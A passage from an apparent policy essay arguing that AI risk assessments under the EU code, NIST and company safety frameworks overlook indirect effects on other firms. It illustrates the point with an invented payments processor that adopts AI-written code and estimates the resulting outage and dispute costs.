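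The code therefore already lists most of what an assessment of indirect effects would need, but it gives these effects less weight than the four compulsory risks. Companies must set measurable thresholds for those four based on what the model can do, but they may use different criteria for other risks if thresholds are unsuitable. Hacker and colleagues expect the four to get most of the attention.

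The section on cyberattacks mentions "automated vulnerability discovery" only as something that helps attackers. A company could complete this section carefully without estimating how many hours software maintainers and banks would spend on repairs. This indirect effect was the main burden of the patch wave for firms that nobody attacked.

### The American framework and the companies' own rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. An organisation first maps the setting in which it will use a system, including the system's intended purposes and the people it might affect, then measures and manages the risks. The framework's examples of harm include "harm to the global financial system, supply chain, or interrelated systems". It also recommends contingency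 plans for failures of high-risk AI from outside suppliers, but it has no procedure for identifying which distant firms in the supply chain a system could affect.

The largest AI companies have written safety frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared eight companies with the EU code and listed frameworks for five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It counted "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" as severe harm, so an economic cascade could be large enough to qualify. But it tracked only risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which would exclude a slow shock such as the loss of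 a country's translation agencies.

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model. It reports the results of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Readers can learn from it how well the model finds software flaws, but not who will have to repair them.

Adding indirect effects to a risk framework is easier than making the addition useful. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary company, and its list of risks includes critical infrastructure and economic security. A company that adopted this list would still need a way to decide how much disruption to other firms is too much.

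### Financial supervision of outside suppliers

Financial regulators come closest to examining a production network. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, lets supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system and oversee them directly. Supervisors choose these suppliers based on how much damage their failure would do, how many important institutions rely on them, and how easily they could be replaced. Size and replaceability also determine the damage in Baqaee and Farhi's theory. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

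DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind important services. These registers let supervisors see when many banks depend on the same company, even if the banks don't know it. Under a similar regime in Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system".

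These rules apply only to finance and mainly address suppliers that fail or are attacked. They would not cover a supplier whose AI works well but creates work for everyone else.

### The case for looking further

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people usually sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as the person who misused the system or the part that broke. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, AI that made it easier to find a country's nuclear submarines could make war more likely, even if the system worked perfectly and nobody misused it.

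The patch wave fits this description well, because most of the extra work came from defenders who used AI as its makers intended. An assessment that covered only misuse and accidents would have missed it.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give further reasons why tests of single models miss such effects. They describe a company's mental-health chatbot to which an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One program retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply on that basis. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress, although each part may have worked as designed. Neumann and Singh conclude that auditors should examine the parts in combination as well as separately. Their cascades occur within one AI service, so they support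 tracing effects between firms only by analogy.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model's abilities can grow after release without any change to the model. Customers can give it more computing time, connect it to new tools or combine it with data that its maker has never seen. Wide use can also have effects that testing a single model would not reveal, such as errors that many firms share or AI agents that trigger reactions in one another in financial markets. Goemans and colleagues recommend keeping model tests but adding rules for the companies, cloud services and AI agents involved. They present an argument rather than measurements, and most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if others took on more of the responsibility.

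Researchers can look for some of these effects before they happen. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, worked through scenarios for an electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid, AI agents that trade electricity might all react to the same signals and cause wild price swings, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. Scenarios like these can identify a danger, but they do not estimate its probability or cost.

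### Objections and replies

No company needs a complete map of who depends on whom to assess indirect effects, and such a map would also help attackers choose targets. AI companies can object that they know too little, since a developer knows which firms pay for its model but rarely who buys from those firms. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers cannot predict every use of their models. But each firm can report its own main suppliers and customers to a supervisor who keeps the information confidential, as financial firms already do for technology contracts under DORA. The developer could add which sectors its largest customers belong to. This would be harder outside finance, because most sectors have no comparable register.

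A wider duty might also make it unclear who is responsible. If a model maker, a software company and a bank must all consider the same distant harm, each can assume that another has dealt with it. Assigning responsibility is difficult even within one company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an entire report on how a model maker should divide four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them, and checking that the people in the other three roles have done their work.

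The remedy is to give each party a separate task. The developer can report what a new model can do and when others will get it, the firm using it can report how often it fails, and a supervisor can combine these reports. A firm can have a duty to report without being liable for every later loss. Neumann and Singh argue that responsibility is already unclear because nobody traces how the parts affect one another. If they are right, a wider assessment would help settle who should fix a problem.

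Forecasting is a more serious difficulty, because estimates of distant effects can differ several-fold even when the initial shock is known. Hacker and colleagues report a worry among legal scholars about "risk theatre", in which long documents give an appearance of control. These problems are a good reason not to block a release because of one estimate of its effects on GDP, but a weaker reason not to list the firms that would have to respond, since a bank can hire testers or arrange a second supplier without knowing the exact size of the shock. The EU code already accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of numbers.

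Assessments also delay benefits. If Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview until someone had estimated the repair work, defenders would have found flaws later, and attackers with other models might have found some of them first. EU lawmakers were concerned enough about such delays to postpone their own rules by 16 months. However, developers could do much of the assessment during a limited release, when they can learn how much work a model creates while few people have access to it. A wider assessment is worthwhile only when many firms depend on a product's output and cannot quickly replace it, which is not the case for most AI products.

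Perhaps governments and sector regulators, rather than AI companies, should assess indirect effects. Current law mostly works this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions with no leading AI developer. Their laws mostly place duties on firms that use AI and on firms that regulators already supervise. Four in five of the responsible bodies had their mandates before general-purpose AI existed. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

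This objection is right for effects that the whole industry causes together, such as the memory shortage. But regulators depend on developers to learn what is coming. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code complained in 2025 that nobody at the Commission was assigned to follow the newest AI developments, and they called for a dedicated unit. Each regulator also sees mainly its own sector, so there may be no regulator that follows a shock from software to hospitals.

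### An illustration: AI-written code at a payments processor

In this invented example, a payments processor passes card payments between shops and banks. It handles $100 billion of sales a year in a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion, and charges shops 0.5%, or $500 million, which just covers its costs. It then lets an AI system take over most changes to its code. Its annual software costs fall from $100 million to $50 million, and the number of code changes rises from 50 to 500 a month.

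Writing software is not one of the Act's eight areas, so the system would probably not be high-risk. The processor might still assess it voluntarily with the NIST framework. The table compares what a direct-use assessment would record with what a wider one would add.

| Step | Direct-use assessment | Wider assessment | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys | The engineers who use the AI | Shops, and which of them have no other way to take cards | The processor, from its contracts |
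| Size and replaceability | Money saved on software work | Sales that shops would lose in an outage | The processor, with retailers' associations |
| Limited capacity | Time the processor's staff need to review code | Backlogs at banks and makers of shop tills | Banks and till makers |
| Shared suppliers | Security and reliability of the AI company | Whether other processors use the same model or cloud | Financial supervisors |
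| After release | Faults in the code | Small incidents, disputes and time needed to switch processors | The processor, reporting to supervisors |

A payment processor's contracts list the shops it serves, but not how long each can manage without it. A furniture shop can ask a customer to come back tomorrow, while a pharmacy or petrol station often can't. The processor should therefore ask the shops whether they have a second processor or accept cash, starting with those whose customers cannot wait.

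The payment processor's sales share is 0.05%. The AI saves it $50 million, or 10% of its costs, so Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 0.005% of GDP, which is also $50 million. The sales share is a good measure of this gain but a poor measure of the harm from an outage, which also depends on how easily customers can replace the service. The processor handles about $274 million of payments a day. If 60% of customers pay another way or return later, shops lose about $110 million of sales in a one-day outage, 80 times what the processor normally earns in fees in a day.

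Lost sales are not all lost income, because shops keep most of the goods. If each dollar of lost sales costs a shop 30 cents in profit and spoiled stock, the day's outage costs shops about $33 million. One additional outage like this every eight months would cancel the AI's savings. The AI might also prevent outages by testing code more thoroughly, so this is a limit to check against, not a prediction. The processor would be a poor judge of that limit on its own, because it keeps the savings unless competition forces its fees down, while the shops bear most of the loss.

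**Limited capacity.** Some faults cause problems without stopping payments. Suppose a bad change makes the processor charge 1% of customers twice for a day. If payments average $40, the processor handles nearly 7 million a day, so it makes about 68,500 duplicate charges. If a quarter of those customers complain, banks receive about 17,000 additional disputes. If bank staff can handle only 500 extra disputes a day, the backlog takes 34 days to clear, although engineers may fix the code within an hour.

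Even good changes create work for other companies. Suppose a payment processor goes from 50 changes a month to 500, and one in ten affects how shop tills connect to it. Till makers then have to test 50 changes a month instead of 5. Only they know how many they can manage, so the processor has to ask them before it speeds up.

A shop that signs up with a second payment processor may have no real backup if both processors run on one cloud or use the same AI model to write their code. Neither the shop nor the processors can easily find this out, because rivals don't publish their contracts. In the EU, payment firms keep registers of their technology contracts under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and supervisors can compare them. These registers may not show how many payment firms use an AI model to change live systems, but the company that provides the model could tell supervisors.

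After release, small incidents give an earlier signal than major outages, which are too rare to monitor usefully. If major outages happen once every few years, it could take decades to tell whether AI had made them more common. Suppose that 1 change in 200 caused a small incident when people wrote the code. At 500 changes a month, the processor should expect 7.5 small incidents in three months if the AI's code causes them at the same rate, and 15 if it causes them twice as often. If the rate were unchanged, 15 or more would occur only about 1% of the time, so the processor could probably detect a doubling within a quarter.

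Current reporting rules would miss most of this information. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's and California's rules, which found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and neither requires near misses to be reported. A payments supervisor could require both kinds of reporting, along with regular tests of how quickly shops can switch to another processor.

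The processor could also send each change to 1% of shops first and agree with its supervisor on the incident rate at which it will slow down. Its record would become less useful whenever the AI company replaced the model, because the new one might make different mistakes. The AI company should announce updates in advance so that the processor can return to a slower pace and start a new record.
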